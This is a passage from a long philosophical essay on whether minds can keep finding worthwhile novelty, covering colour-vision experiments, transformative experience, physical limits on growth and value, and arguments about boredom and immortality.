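Two years later, Mancuso, Hauswirth and colleagues (2009), in *Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates*, reported an experiment on adult squirrel monkeys that had been red-green colour-blind since birth. The researchers injected a virus carrying the human L-pigment gene behind the monkeys' retinas, and an estimated 15% to 36% of the M cones began to make the new pigment as well as their own. In the colour tests, two treated monkeys had to touch a coloured patch hidden among grey dots, and they received juice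 when they got it right. The brightness of the dots varied so that the monkeys could not use it to find the patch.

Before treatment, the two monkeys had always failed to pick out certain blue-greens and red-violets in more than a year of tests. They began to succeed about 20 weeks after the injections, when the new gene had become fully active, while untreated colour-blind monkeys kept failing. The improvement lasted for more than two years, though the treated monkeys still needed the colours to be at least two and a half times as strong as a female monkey with natural three-cone vision did.

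Tests by Mancuso and colleagues give strong evidence that the monkeys gained a new dimension of colour discrimination. The monkeys could tell blue-green from red-violet directly. They could also see the slightly different hues to which their blind spot could have moved if they had only become more sensitive to red light and stayed colour-blind. The new ability appeared in adult brains without any sign of extensive rewiring, and the researchers suggest that the new signals may have used circuits that already served blue and yellow.

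But Mancuso and colleagues say they can't know whether the monkeys have new inner sensations of red and green. Even if the monkeys do, those sensations would be familiar to most humans. The experiment would then support Pearce's claim that changing the hardware can open up a kind of experience, but it wouldn't add to the kinds we already know about. It also fits the point that intelligence is not enough, since an untreated monkey couldn't have passed the test however clever it was.

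### Olo, a colour outside the normal range

An experiment on people is more informative because they can say what they see. Every wavelength that stimulates the eye's M cones also stimulates neighbouring types of cone, so no natural light stimulates M cones alone. Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025) got around this by aiming a laser at individual cells, as described in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*.

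They first mapped 1,000 to 2,000 cones in each subject's retina and identified the type of each. An infrared camera then tracked the eye's constant small movements while the laser delivered about 100,000 tiny doses of light per second to the chosen cells. The subjects saw a small square slightly away from the centre of their gaze, a little less than twice as wide as the full moon. When the laser aimed only at M cones, they saw a colour the researchers named "olo".

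Five people made 222 colour matches under various conditions. They had to add white to olo before it matched the purest blue-green light available. They gave olo the top score of 4 for saturation (the strength of a colour), against an average of 2.9 for pure light of a similar hue. When the researchers deliberately aimed the laser two cells away from its target, the subjects saw only the laser's ordinary colour.

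Three of the five subjects had co-written the study and the other two worked in one of the laboratories, but none of the three co-authors knew which condition they were seeing. My Modern Met's *What is Olo?* reports that more people have since seen olo. The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the light that cones absorbed went to cells neighbouring the targets, so olo might look even stronger with more accurate aim.

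Olo is outside the range of normal colour vision, but the subjects described it with words such as "teal" and "green, a little blue". In Gonville & Caius College's *Explaining the discovery of a 'new' colour* (2025), the vision scientist John Mollon praises the technical achievement but says that olo is "not a new hue". He thinks people might see something similar by staring at the opposite colour and then looking at a blue-green light. Fong and colleagues reply to such suggestions that after-effects fade quickly and are hard to measure. The Independent quotes another vision scientist, John Barbur, who calls olo just a more saturated green. In *Is there a colour never seen before*, the science writer Philip Ball thinks the researchers can fairly claim a novel colour because the signal is so unnatural, but he accepts that the brain interprets it as a kind of green.

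Mollon and Barbur seem right about the quality of the experience. Olo extends a familiar scale, as a note higher than any you had heard would extend the scale of pitch. It doesn't add a new kind of experience, as sight would for someone born blind, or red would for someone who had only ever seen blue and yellow.

Some women carry a gene for a fourth cone pigment, but they may not offer a better test. The Bulgarian newspaper Trud reports that Jenny Bosten and her colleagues tested 24 women thought to have the gene. Only one reliably saw colour differences invisible to people with three types of cone. Bosten says that we could never know how the world looks to such a person. The woman herself can't easily describe the difference, because she has never had ordinary colour vision to compare with hers.

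Fong and colleagues propose an experiment that would avoid this problem. Their laser could stimulate some of a person's cones as if they contained a fourth pigment, or give a colour-blind person the signals that a missing pigment would produce. If the brain learned to use the new signals, the person could compare their new vision with their old and report whether they saw a new hue or only new shades of old ones. No published work on olo or the animals answers that question yet.

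### What psychedelic drugs add

Pearce also draws evidence from psychedelic drugs. People who take LSD, DMT or ketamine often say the experience was unlike anything in ordinary life and impossible to describe. He doesn't claim the drugs reveal deep truths, and he notes that plants make such compounds to confuse the animals that eat them. He compares users to "babbling idiots" who at least know that other kinds of experience exist.

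These reports are weaker evidence than the colour experiments. A person who remembers an indescribable state may have had a new quality of experience, a strange mixture of old ones, or perhaps only a strong feeling that something new was happening. Drugs can produce that feeling by themselves. The psychologist William James experimented with nitrous oxide and found afterwards that words which had seemed to capture a profound truth were nonsense, although the sense of profound meaning remained. Drug users also lack anything like the adjustable lights that Fong's subjects used to compare colours.

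### Judging an experience before having it

Anyone offered a new kind of feeling would want to know whether it was worth having. In 1974 the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that we can't know what it is like to be a bat, even with a complete scientific account of its sonar. Imagining yourself hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in your mouth would only tell you what it would be like for *you* to behave like a bat. Pearce thinks the bat is one of the easier cases, because it is a fellow mammal and its sonar tracks real objects. Researchers who gave themselves bat-like brains could at least point at a moth and agree on what to call the experience. They couldn't do this for most of the states Pearce has in mind, which have never tracked anything.

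Frank Jackson's Mary, the colour scientist in the black-and-white room, faces the same barrier, although the experience she lacks is one that other humans have. Jackson originally concluded that physical facts can't be all the facts, though he later changed his mind. Mary can't know what red looks like, but she can learn that nearly everyone who sees colour is glad of it. The first person deciding whether to try a new kind of qualia would have no such testimony.

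The philosopher L. A. Paul turned this into a problem about rational choice in *Transformative Experience* (2014). The standard way to make a risky decision is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose a surgeon offers you a new sense, with a 90% chance that the operation works. To do the calculation, you need a number for how good the new sense would be, which you can't find without having the sense. If you guess that the number lies somewhere between −100 and +100, your decision will depend almost entirely on how you spread the probability across that range.

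Testimony doesn't fully solve the problem either, because an experience can change what people want. Paul asks you to imagine that your friends have become vampires and all say they love it. They may be right, but becoming vampires could also have given them the tastes that make them say so. The same problem affects Lewis's test of what you would want to want if you were perfectly acquainted with something. If becoming acquainted with it changes your wants, the test may not measure your current values at all.

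Pearce's partial solution is that once scientists have mastered the brain's reward circuits, they could guarantee that any new experience would be pleasant, even if nobody could predict what else it would be like. Everyday life gives this some support, since pleasantness seems able to change while much of the rest of an experience stays the same. For example, the same food can be delicious when you are hungry and sickening when you are full. But all the evidence comes from familiar feelings, and a guarantee of pleasure would satisfy only people who think pleasure is what matters.

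A trial period would help more. Suppose someone tries 100 new states for an hour each. Ninety-nine are bad, and each lowers well-being by 10 units. One is good and adds 1 unit per hour for as long as it lasts. The good state would make up for the 990 units lost in about six weeks. Exploring could therefore be worthwhile even if nearly all new experiences were bad, provided that the explorer could stop at will, suffered no lasting harm and could still judge soundly afterwards.

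### New forms of suffering

Those conditions may not hold, and early attempts to create new pleasures could easily create new pains instead. Pearce himself expects accidents and personal tragedies until people have secure control over pleasure and pain. He cites mice that scientists engineered to have extra copies of a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better but were also more sensitive to pain. A human who copied the change might try to cancel the side effect with a second gene, and then need a third to correct the second.

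There is no reason to expect every new kind of experience to be pleasant. If engineers can build feelings as far beyond human joy as sight is beyond blindness, others could presumably build feelings as far beyond human agony. Pearce mentions "dolorium", a hypothetical form of matter arranged to suffer as much as possible. People have words for grief, nausea and dread because many have felt them. A being with a new kind of misery would have no shared word for it and, like the man in the blind tribe, might be unable to convince anyone that something was wrong.

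A mind's behaviour might not reveal that it is suffering. Pearce's argument for gradients of bliss implies that gradients of misery would work too, and he accepts this. A mind whose moods ran from −40 to −20 would have as wide a range to guide it as one whose moods ran from +20 to +40. It could learn, plan and solve problems well without ever having a moment that was better than feeling nothing. On Pearce's theory, only living brains are at risk of this. If functionalists are right, software could be too, and a programmer could create such a mind by accident and copy it a million times before anyone checked.

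## The view that worthwhile novelty runs out

Writers who expect endless new thoughts and those who expect new kinds of feeling both assume that a growing mind will keep finding new things worth having. The simplest objection is that a mind made of a finite amount of matter can only be in a finite number of states, so it must eventually repeat itself.

### Exact repetition

A memory of three bits has eight possible states, and a memory of N bits has 2^N. Suppose a mind of N bits gets no outside input or extra memory, and each of its states determines the next. Within 2^N steps it must return to an earlier state, and it will then repeat the same loop forever. Physics suggests that anything of limited size has a limited number of possible states. According to Wikipedia's *Bekenstein bound*, there is a maximum amount of information that a region of finite size and energy can contain.

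The argument is sound, but the numbers are so large that it is almost irrelevant. A mind with 10^15 bits (a quadrillion) has 2^(10^15) possible states, a number with about 301 trillion digits. If it changed state a trillion times a second for 10^100 years, it would pass through a number of states with only 120 digits. It might start to repeat before using all its states. But even if a purely random rule took it from each state to the next, it would typically pass through about the square root of the maximum number of states before repeating, which is still a number with about 150 trillion digits.

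Exact repetition wouldn't bore the mind either. Its memories are part of its state, so returning to an earlier state would erase its memories of everything it had done since. The thousandth time round the loop would feel exactly like the first. Someone might still object to living in a loop for other reasons, as many people would object to living in a convincing illusion.

A growing mind can avoid exact repetition with little extra memory, since each added bit doubles the number of possible states. A 333-bit counter has more than 10^100 states, so a mind could live through the same afternoon 10^100 times, with the counter going up by one each time, and never be in the same state twice. Almost nobody would call those afternoons new in a way that mattered.

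How long worthwhile novelty lasts therefore depends on how many states differ from one another in a way worth having. If the answers to 30 yes-or-no questions captured everything that could make one experience worth having in addition to another, there would be about a billion such experiences. A mind that had one per second would get through them in 34 years. With 60 questions, they would last about 36 billion years, more than twice the present age of the universe. The number of questions can't exceed the mind's quadrillion bits, but nobody knows how far below that limit it is.

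### Hanson's count of atoms

In *Limits to Growth*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) counts atoms instead of states. He assumes the world economy doubles roughly every 15 years. At that rate, it would double about 667 times in 10,000 years and grow by a factor of about 10^200. But our galaxy, which holds most of the mass within a million light years, has only about 10^70 atoms. With a starting population of about ten billion, each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living, or one person with a standard of living 10^140 times higher.

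Hanson thinks it is physically impossible to fit that many worthwhile lives into an atom. To show how good the single life would have to be, he imagines a woman living at bare subsistence who can choose between a guaranteed income and a gamble. The guaranteed income is today's average, which is 20 times hers. In the gamble, she rolls 69 ten-sided dice and receives 10^140 times her present income if every die shows a 1.

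Suppose the benefit she gets from an income is its square root, so that subsistence is worth 1 to her. The average income is then worth about 4.5, and the jackpot is worth 10^70. Her chance of winning is 1 in 10^69, so rolling the dice is worth about 11 on average (10 from the jackpot and 1 from the income she keeps if she loses). That is more than 4.5, so she should roll. Hardly anyone would, and Hanson concludes that no experience could be that good for "creatures like us".

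This result depends heavily on the square root. If the benefit of an income is instead its logarithm, another common assumption in economics, the jackpot is only about 108 times as great an improvement as the average income. She should then refuse the dice unless her chance of winning is better than about 1 in 108. On this assumption, an economy could grow by enormous factors while people's lives improved by a much more believable amount. That makes the growth sound less absurd, but it would disappoint anyone hoping for life to become enormously better.

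In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reaches a similar conclusion but assumes slower growth of 2% a year, roughly the rate of the richest economies in recent decades. At that rate, the economy doubles every 35 years and grows to about 3 × 10^70 times its present size in 8,200 years. Our descendants couldn't have left the galaxy by then, so each atom in it would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. If digital minds or advanced AI made the economy double every year instead, it would reach this size within 250 years.

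Finding more matter would barely prolong growth. The economy would grow tenfold about every 50 years at Hanson's steady growth rate and every 116 years at Karnofsky's. If the galaxy had a trillion times as many atoms as people think, growth could continue for only another 600 years at the faster rate or 1,400 at the slower one. Vinding makes the same point about energy in *The future of growth*, calculating that turning all the galaxy's ordinary matter that isn't already in stars into stars, at no cost, would support 2.3% annual growth for only about 50 more years.

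Very generous assumptions about future value also imply only a small annual return on today's investment. In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) imagine that people instantly settle the galaxy and turn all of its mass into about 4 × 10^40 human beings. If each one produced a million dollars of value a year for 100,000 years, the total would be a return of about 0.08% a year on everything humanity could invest today. If each produced 10^100 dollars a year, the return would be only 0.3%.

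### Learning everything worth knowing

These calculations show that rapid growth must end, but they don't show that people will run out of new things to enjoy. A civilisation with a fixed number of atoms could keep finding better ways to arrange them. Hanson therefore also has to claim that "we'll eventually learn everything worth knowing about how to arrange atoms". In *The End of Possibility*, he predicts that after a relatively brief era of change, possibilities will be "known and fixed" for trillions of years.

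In a passage from his book *The Age of Em* that Business Insider reprinted in *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, he accepts that an effectively infinite number of designs would remain to be searched. But he expects useful discoveries to become astronomically rarer, first in physical technology and perhaps a little later in art and entertainment. For example, suppose the first great discovery takes a year and each later one takes ten times as long as the one before. The eleventh would take ten billion years. There would always be something new to find, but almost everyone who ever lived would see no progress.

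This is the most plausible form of the pessimistic view, because it doesn't require the supply of good things to be finite. But the example depends on each discovery taking ten times as long as the last. If each took one year longer than the last, there would be about 150,000 discoveries in the same ten billion years or so. Smarter minds might also search faster. We can't tell from Hanson's count of atoms which pattern is right.

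Readers of Overcoming Bias, the blog where he made the argument, raised similar doubts. One replied that there are so many ways to arrange atoms that we will probably never find all the good ones. Another answered that nearly all those arrangements are disordered and worthless. Both could be right, since a tiny fraction of an enormous number can still be enormous. A third pointed out that nobody can measure how much worthwhile knowledge is left. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, argues in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"* that people will keep discovering new areas of innovation as old ones slow down. A few centuries of discovery are reasonable evidence about the next few centuries, but weak evidence about the next million years.

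Hanson had once told Yudkowsky, "I know of no law limiting economic value per atom." This doesn't quite contradict his later argument, which is about what humans can enjoy. No known law of physics limits how much someone can value an atom, but human psychology might. He even allows that someone could perhaps design creatures that could value things far more than we do. His argument is therefore much stronger against endless improvement in human lives than in the lives of very different minds.

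### Whether virtual reality escapes the limit

Hanson was replying to his fellow economist Bryan Caplan, who had asked in an Econlib post (2009) why growth couldn't continue for ever inside simulations. "Economics is about value, not matter," Caplan wrote. If people accept virtual goods as substitutes for real ones, he argued, everyone could rule a private utopia, and few would care whether it was accurate in microscopic detail.

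Several of Caplan's readers pointed out that simulations still run on matter. A civilisation would have to choose between running more minds and giving each mind a richer world. More efficient simulations would postpone that choice, but by the same reasoning as before, making them a trillion times more efficient would allow only a few more centuries of growth at Hanson's rate.

Unenumerated's *Staving off cosmic Malthus* (2009) raises the possibility that counting atoms understates the room available for information or minds. A commenter on Overcoming Bias roughly estimated that if engineers could turn the Sun's protons and neutrons into light, the light might store about 10^97 bits, while the whole solar system has about 10^57 atoms. An economy doubling every 15 years would use up those 40 extra powers of ten in 2,000 years.

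Hanson's main reply is that better simulations would soon stop making much difference to the person inside. He thinks films and video games already provide much of what virtual reality could offer, and that higher resolution or better stories would improve on them by a far smaller factor than growth requires. A gamer who commented on Overcoming Bias agreed, saying that doubling the number of planets in a game would soon stop making it more fun, and that extra detail would add little once the game looked like real life.

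Caplan answered in *Robin's Atoms* with an imaginary universe that contains one person and a perfect virtual reality machine. Whatever this person thinks of happens. Caplan asked why we shouldn't call such a standard of living infinitely higher than ours. Hanson replied by asking what a person would give up for it. If being a god were infinitely better than an ordinary life, it would be worth sacrificing half of one's income for any chance of it, however small. He doubted that anyone would make that sacrifice for an arbitrarily small chance.

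The reply is fairly convincing for humans, though people are bad at thinking about tiny probabilities. Caplan's example also has a simpler problem. The god can have only what they can think of, and they appreciate it with an ordinary human brain. Such a mind may find a virtual cathedral the size of a galaxy no more impressive than one the size of a mountain. The machine would do more good if it also enlarged the mind, and then the amount of matter it needed would be important again.

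### An experience worth 10^85 dollars

Karnofsky considers a more extreme escape in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* (2021). If somebody discovered an experience that the market valued at 10^85 of today's dollars, one person's having it would be worth about 10^71 years of world output, since the world economy produces a little under 10^14 dollars a year. The person enjoying all this value would contain only about 10^28 atoms, so nobody would have to fit an economy into each atom of the galaxy.

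Karnofsky then asks how good the experience would have to be. If you valued your own life at no more than a year of world output and didn't mind risk, you would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it. Even if every atom in the galaxy were a person and they all took this gamble, there would be about a 90% chance that they would all die without anyone winning. Karnofsky admits that people do mind risk, and that someone might pay a vast sum for an experience without valuing it that much more than their own life. He uses the gamble to convey the size of the number, much as Hanson used the dice.

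Karnofsky also starts from familiar pleasures. He supposes that the best second of your life was worth as much as the whole world's output that year, and that as many people as there are atoms in the galaxy each have a year in which every second is that good. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the total is about 3 × 10^77 times today's annual output. Growth of 2% a year would reach that level in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky says 9,150 because he mistakenly uses ten times too many seconds in a year.) To match another 1,200 years of growth, each person's year would have to be about 20 billion times better still.

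Karnofsky accepts that none of this is a mathematical proof, and that some way of arranging matter might create this much value. But he thinks it would require changing human experience fundamentally. He also expects that people who understood value well enough to do this would approach the limits quickly, not improve by 2% a year for thousands of years. This seems right, and it also means that optimists can accept his conclusion about growth. They can agree that progress will be sudden and then slow down, and still believe that life after the slowdown will be enormously better than ours. (One of Karnofsky's readers suggested that consciousness might have economies of scale, so that larger minds get more value from each unit of computation.)

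### Whether large numbers are large pleasures

Sandberg and Manheim offer a more general reason to expect a ceiling. If a finite region allows only a finite number of arrangements of matter, one of them must be at least as good as all the others. They also assume that values depend on the physical world, including the brains of those who hold them. So no decision can create infinite value, unless physics is wrong in some fairly fundamental way.

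A finite ceiling could still be extremely high. A commenter on Overcoming Bias observed that the Bekenstein bound limits how many states a region can have, not how valuable any of them is. Sandberg and Manheim estimate that the space humanity could reach in 100,000 years could in theory store 10^134 bits. If value can rise only in proportion to the number of bits, an economy doubling every 15 years would reach the limit in under 7,000 years. But if value can rise in proportion to the number of possible arrangements of those bits, growth of 2% a year could last for more than 10^135 years.

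In *Continuous Improvement*, Yudkowsky considers a digital mind that stores the strength of its pleasure in a common 64-bit number format, which can represent values up to about 10^308. If a larger number really meant a stronger feeling, only 64 bits would be enough for a pleasure 10^308 times as strong as an ordinary one. Even so, a mind whose pleasure rose by 10% a year would reach the maximum in under 7,500 years and need a larger format.

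He doesn't claim that this would work, since nobody knows what a system has to do with its bits to have a feeling. The format also keeps only about 16 significant digits, so near the top of the range, adding a human lifetime of joy would leave the stored number unchanged. Sandberg and Manheim raise a similar problem for any scheme that represents ever larger numbers in a fixed number of bits, because it must lose the ability to store some smaller numbers exactly. They argue that valuing things requires comparing them, so a mind that can't register a difference can't value it.

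At the other extreme, stronger pleasure might need proportionally more matter. Yudkowsky jokingly calculates that if an orgasm releases a microgram of the relevant brain chemicals, one about 10^47 times as strong would need so much of them that they would collapse into a black hole. If orgasms improved by 10% a year, they would reach that strength in less than 1,200 years.

### How long a mind could keep improving

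Yudkowsky's more serious calculation concerns a mind that wants its life to improve by a fixed percentage every year. He starts from the hedonic treadmill, people's tendency to get used to good fortune. Lottery winners, for example, soon end up about as happy as anyone else. He asks whether a mind could avoid this by improving its life faster than it gets used to the improvements.

The mind might need *percentage* improvements because of Weber's law, under which the smallest change people notice is proportional to the starting amount. Someone who can barely tell a 100-gram weight from a 102-gram one needs a change of about 20 grams to notice a difference in a one-kilogram weight. If how good life feels follows the same pattern, each noticeable improvement must be larger than the last. Yudkowsky adds that larger minds would form larger memories, so they might need to grow by a percentage each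 year just to store them.

Suppose value grows as the cube of the resources a mind uses, and the mind wants 2% more value every year. Ten times the resources give 1,000 times the value. At 2% a year, value grows 1,000-fold in about 350 years, so the mind needs ten times the resources every 350 years. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, which allows at most 80 tenfold increases, so this growth could last about 28,000 years.

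This figure rests on an unstated assumption that the mind starts with one atom. A human brain has about 10^26, so a mind that starts at that size has only 54 tenfold increases left, which would take about 19,000 years. Light travels only 19,000 light years in that time, so the mind couldn't reach most of the atoms it would need. Its growth would last about 15,000 years if it used only the galaxy's 10^70 atoms, and nearly 11,000 if it used only the solar system's 10^57.

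How value grows with resources matters far more than the number of atoms available. The table shows how long a mind could improve by 2% a year if it started with as many atoms as a human brain has and could somehow use all 10^80.

| How value depends on resources | Years of 2% improvement |
|---|---|
| Starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each tenfold increase | about 200 |
| Rises in proportion | about 6,300 |
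| Rises as the cube | about 19,000 |
| Doubles with each extra brain's worth of atoms | about 3.5 × 10^55 |

In the last case, the mind needs to add only one brain's worth of atoms every 35 years. Yudkowsky doesn't rule this out, since his upper limit on the growth of fun is exponential. His figure of 28,000 years therefore follows from an assumption and is not a prediction. The pessimists' view requires value to grow much more slowly than exponentially, while optimists who also want steady percentage gains need it to grow almost exponentially.

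The required percentage matters too. On the cube rule, a mind satisfied with 0.1% a year would last about 370,000 years instead of 19,000.

The calculation is also about improvement rather than novelty. Running out of atoms would stop a composer's symphonies from improving by 2% a year, but on this account she could still write a completely new one every month, each as good as the last, without needing a larger brain.

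### Percentage gains and steady gains

A mind content with a fixed *amount* of improvement each year could keep improving for far longer than one that needs a fixed percentage. Suppose value rises in proportion to resources, and the mind adds 2% of one human brain every year. After 1,000 years it would be the size of 21 human brains. It would take about 5 × 10^55 years to use 10^80 atoms, whereas a mind growing by 2% of its current size each year would take only 6,300.

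Yudkowsky thinks such a mind could last until the end of the universe on many theories of cosmology, and could even have children. If each mind and the population both grow at a steady rate, their total needs grow with the square of time, while a civilisation expanding at nearly the speed of light could claim a volume that grows with the cube. One of his readers objected that the information a sphere can hold grows only with its surface area, which leaves much less spare capacity. Sandberg and Manheim point out that the expansion of the universe probably limits the matter anyone can ever reach, so even steady growth would eventually have to stop.

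Weber's law creates a more immediate problem. If the mind notices only improvements of 2% or more, it will notice one in its first year, but it will wait about 21 years for the next at the age of 1,000 and about 20,000 years at the age of a million. If value rises in proportion to resources, there are only about 6,300 noticeable improvements between one human brain and 10^80 atoms. Growing more slowly could spread them over the lifetime of the universe instead of one a year, but it wouldn't increase their number.

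Engineers could make the mind more sensitive. If it noticed improvements of 0.01%, it would have about 1.2 million of them to look forward to. They could also remove its tendency to get used to things, but Yudkowsky is wary of this because it seems close to removing boredom, which he wants to keep. People also tend to return to a largely inherited level of happiness, called the hedonic set point. If it stops better surroundings from making anyone happier for long, Yudkowsky would delete it "without a qualm". One reader of *Continuous Improvement* disagreed, saying that his own low set point made him create things.

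## The view that a good life does not need endless novelty

People worry about running out of new things to do mainly because they expect to be bored. But a mind that could happily repeat the same experiences might lose little when it ran out of worthwhile new ones, and engineers may one day be able to build such a mind. Philosophers have mostly asked whether a human could live like this.

### Williams's argument that immortality would be tedious

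The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) that anyone who lived for ever would eventually have no reason to go on living. His title comes from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whose elixir has kept her from ageing for 300 years. She finds her life empty, refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, break Williams's argument into steps. What Williams called conditional desires, such as those for food and oxygen, assume that you will go on living but don't give you a reason to. Categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a novel or see your children grow up, do give you a reason. He thought that in an endless life you would eventually satisfy every categorical desire you now have, or lose interest in it. If your character stayed the same, you would then be intolerably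 bored. If you developed completely new desires, you would escape boredom, but the person enjoying that future might not be you. Even if it were you, you might have no reason now to want a life so alien to you.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Jeff McMahan illustrates the worry about changing character. In it, you are 20 and have an illness that will kill you within five years. A new treatment would give you about 60 more years, probably happy ones, but would also change your personality. You would love music you now despise, lose touch with your closest friends and take up projects that seem bizarre to you today. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse.

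David Benatar objects that growing up changes people just as much. A five-year-old who wants to be a footballer may become a philosopher who cares about almost none of the same things, but it would be absurd to say that the child had no reason to want to grow up. Sophie-Grace Chappell adds that a person's projects overlap like the threads in a rope, so a long life can stay connected even if no single project lasts throughout. Against this, Pereira and Timmerman cite Marya Schechtman's earlier point that you can lose your identity slowly as well as quickly, and they give the example of gradually turning into a political extremist. Most people would dread that but would be glad to become gradually wiser. They seem to care more about whether a change is for the better than about how large it is, whereas Williams's argument requires every sufficiently large change to be a loss.

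### Pleasures that repeat

The American philosopher John Martin Fischer thinks that a person can avoid boredom without changing very much. He accepts that some pleasures are "self-exhausting". Once you have climbed Everest or solved a particular proof, you may never want to do it again. Other pleasures are repeatable, such as hearing a favourite song or watching the fireworks on New Year's Eve. You would soon be sick of the song if you played it on a loop, but Fischer sees no reason why you would tire of it if you left enough time between hearings. *Dlaczego nieśmiertelność nie jest taka zła*, a Polish version of his paper on why immortality is not so bad, adds that the mix of experiences has to be varied enough.

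Suppose a fresh song is worth 10 units, each hearing halves how much you would enjoy it next, and half of the lost enjoyment comes back every week. The value of each hearing then settles at a steady level that depends on how often you play the song:

| How often you hear the song | Long-run value of each hearing |
|---|---|
| Every day | 1.7 |
| Every week | 6.7 |
| Every four weeks | 9.7 |

Playing only 28 songs in rotation, one a day, would therefore give 9.7 units of enjoyment a day for ever. But if the lost enjoyment never came back, each song would give no more than 20 units, however often you played it. Fischer's reply depends on enjoyment recovering, as it seems to for many ordinary pleasures. One reader of *In Praise of Boredom* made the same point about eating strawberries every six months.

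The philosopher Shelly Kagan doubts that recovery would continue indefinitely. He thinks that after billions of great paintings, even one you had never seen would no longer be new in a way that could engage you. This is plausible for someone who looks at paintings for what they can teach. Fischer and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin point out that it is much less plausible for friendship, since hardly anyone would say they had already got everything they could out of having friends.

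Gorman takes a position between Williams and Fischer. Some people with unusual psychologies might enjoy living for ever, Gorman concludes, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. In *Holism, Particularity, and the Vividness of Life* (2022), Gorman also argues that Fischer can't both treat meaning as a property of a life as a whole and claim that immortal lives would be recognisably human.

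Forgetting might keep repeated experiences from becoming boring. Christopher Belshaw observes that *Hamlet* bores you the twentieth time only if you remember the other nineteen. In *Goldfish Pool Immortality* (2014), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel notes that a bad enough memory would let you repeat even the pleasure of meeting someone for the first time. Roy Perrett finds this kind of immortality "nauseating", because a person who keeps forgetting their progress either never reaches their goal or has already reached it countless times. Forgetting seems to suit pleasures better than projects, since it lets a reader enjoy the same detective story again but forces a scientist to redo her work.

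### The table-leg carver

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, Peer is a digital copy of a human being who doesn't need to forget, because he can edit his own interests. In a passage quoted in *Complex Novelty*, he has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. His "exoself", software that adjusts his mind from outside, gives him a new passion at random intervals, and each one absorbs him completely while it lasts. Before the table legs, he mastered higher mathematics and proved new results in group theory. Before that, he wrote more than 300 comic operas, and earlier still he spent 67 years studying the brain.

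Peer shows that a mind able to edit itself could repeat one task almost endlessly without getting bored. But, as Williams predicted, he does not remain the same person. Farnell's *Attempting Immortality* (2000) quotes Egan's description of Peer as an "endless series of people", joined only by a faint thread of memory. Peer eventually stops believing that one real person has survived all the changes. Since each passion replaces the last, his life also lacks the overlapping projects that Chappell relies on.

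A mathematician who edited her own mind more carefully could remove only her tendency to tire of mathematics and keep her friends, her sense of humour and her other tastes. A million years later, she could have much the same character and still be enjoying herself. Williams was writing about humans, so her case isn't strictly a counterexample, but it suggests that his dilemma doesn't apply to every possible mind.

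A mind that can edit its own boredom is a problem for Fischer too. He hopes to fill an endless life with repeatable pleasures such as music, food and friendship, which do seem worth repeating. But such a mind can make anything repeatable. If Peer never tires of table legs because of how he has set his mind, his interest is little evidence that they are worth returning to.

Yudkowsky found the passage horrifying. Peer learned nothing from the last table leg that he hadn't learned from the earlier ones, and Yudkowsky thinks a mind that changes so little is hardly experiencing time. He says Peer might as well have edited himself to love noughts and crosses. One reader replied that Peer's exoself chose woodwork at random, not because he had run out of harder things to do. Another couldn't see why solving another irrelevant mathematical problem was better than carving another leg. This objection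 is difficult for Yudkowsky to answer because nobody in Peer's world needs either the theorems or the furniture. He has to argue that learning is valuable in itself, even to someone who wouldn't miss it.

### Where Yudkowsky wants boredom

Yudkowsky's In Praise of Boredom defends this answer. He lists boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, and thinks that losing any one would destroy most of the future's expected value. But he doesn't want a mind to get bored with everything.

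The lowest level includes things like breathing, or switching transistors in a digital mind. A mind can't avoid repeating these, and everything else it does depends on them. The highest level includes thinking, caring about other minds and changing your beliefs when the evidence changes. Someone who got tired of learning from evidence and started believing whatever people posted on 4chan would not gain a worthwhile kind of novelty. Yudkowsky wants minds to look for novelty between these levels, in the particular games, problems and projects that fill their days. Playing a single level of *Super Mario Brothers* for ever lacks novelty in this middle range, and changing the colour of the pixels slightly each time doesn't fix that.

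The same division applies to a mind that can inspect its own workings. If a conscious chess computer could watch its own program run, Yudkowsky would let it exempt the endlessly repeated routines from boredom or stop noticing them. He therefore does not object to all editing of boredom. In his view, Peer's mistake was to edit it in the middle range.

Boredom pushes people to explore, which helps them find better food, tools and ideas. Yudkowsky argues that this is not enough reason to expect every mind to keep boredom, since a mind could do all the exploring it needed without being bored. He imagines an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It would put a lot of effort into research at first, then less as research became less useful, and would spend most of its existence making paperclips by the best method it had found. An alien civilisation might similarly find the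 most exciting level of the most exciting video game and play it for ever.

If he is right, a more intelligent mind won't necessarily want a more varied life. Human boredom may have evolved because exploring was useful, but people now want novelty for its own sake, much as they enjoy sex while using contraception. A future mind would share this preference only if someone gave it to the mind or the mind chose to keep it.

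Yudkowsky is convincing about the paperclip maker but less so about humans. One reader suggested that he was describing his own idea of boredom, since plenty of people are happy to win in the same way year after year. Another contrasted people who enjoy playing *Mario Kart* thousands of times with those who need each new *Final Fantasy*, and proposed giving each group half of the available energy. The *Mario Kart* players could then enjoy themselves for longer, because their fun would use less energy. A third replied that lives which look repetitive from a distance contain many small changes, and that nearly everyone would find exact repetition unbearable. This seems likely for people as they are, but it doesn't give a mind with no taste for novelty a reason to acquire one. Yudkowsky also imagines aliens who get bored more easily than we do. They might lose interest in humanity after watching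 one day of one person's life, and we would find their civilisation needlessly chaotic.

### Interestingness in *Deep Utopia*

Nobody in the solved world that Bostrom describes has to *feel* bored. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* explains that people there could always fall back on artificial bliss and a sense of profound meaning, both produced by acting directly on their brains. But a life could feel fascinating and still be dull, just as a drunk can be fascinated by his own dull story, so Bostrom also asks how "objectively boring" such lives would be.

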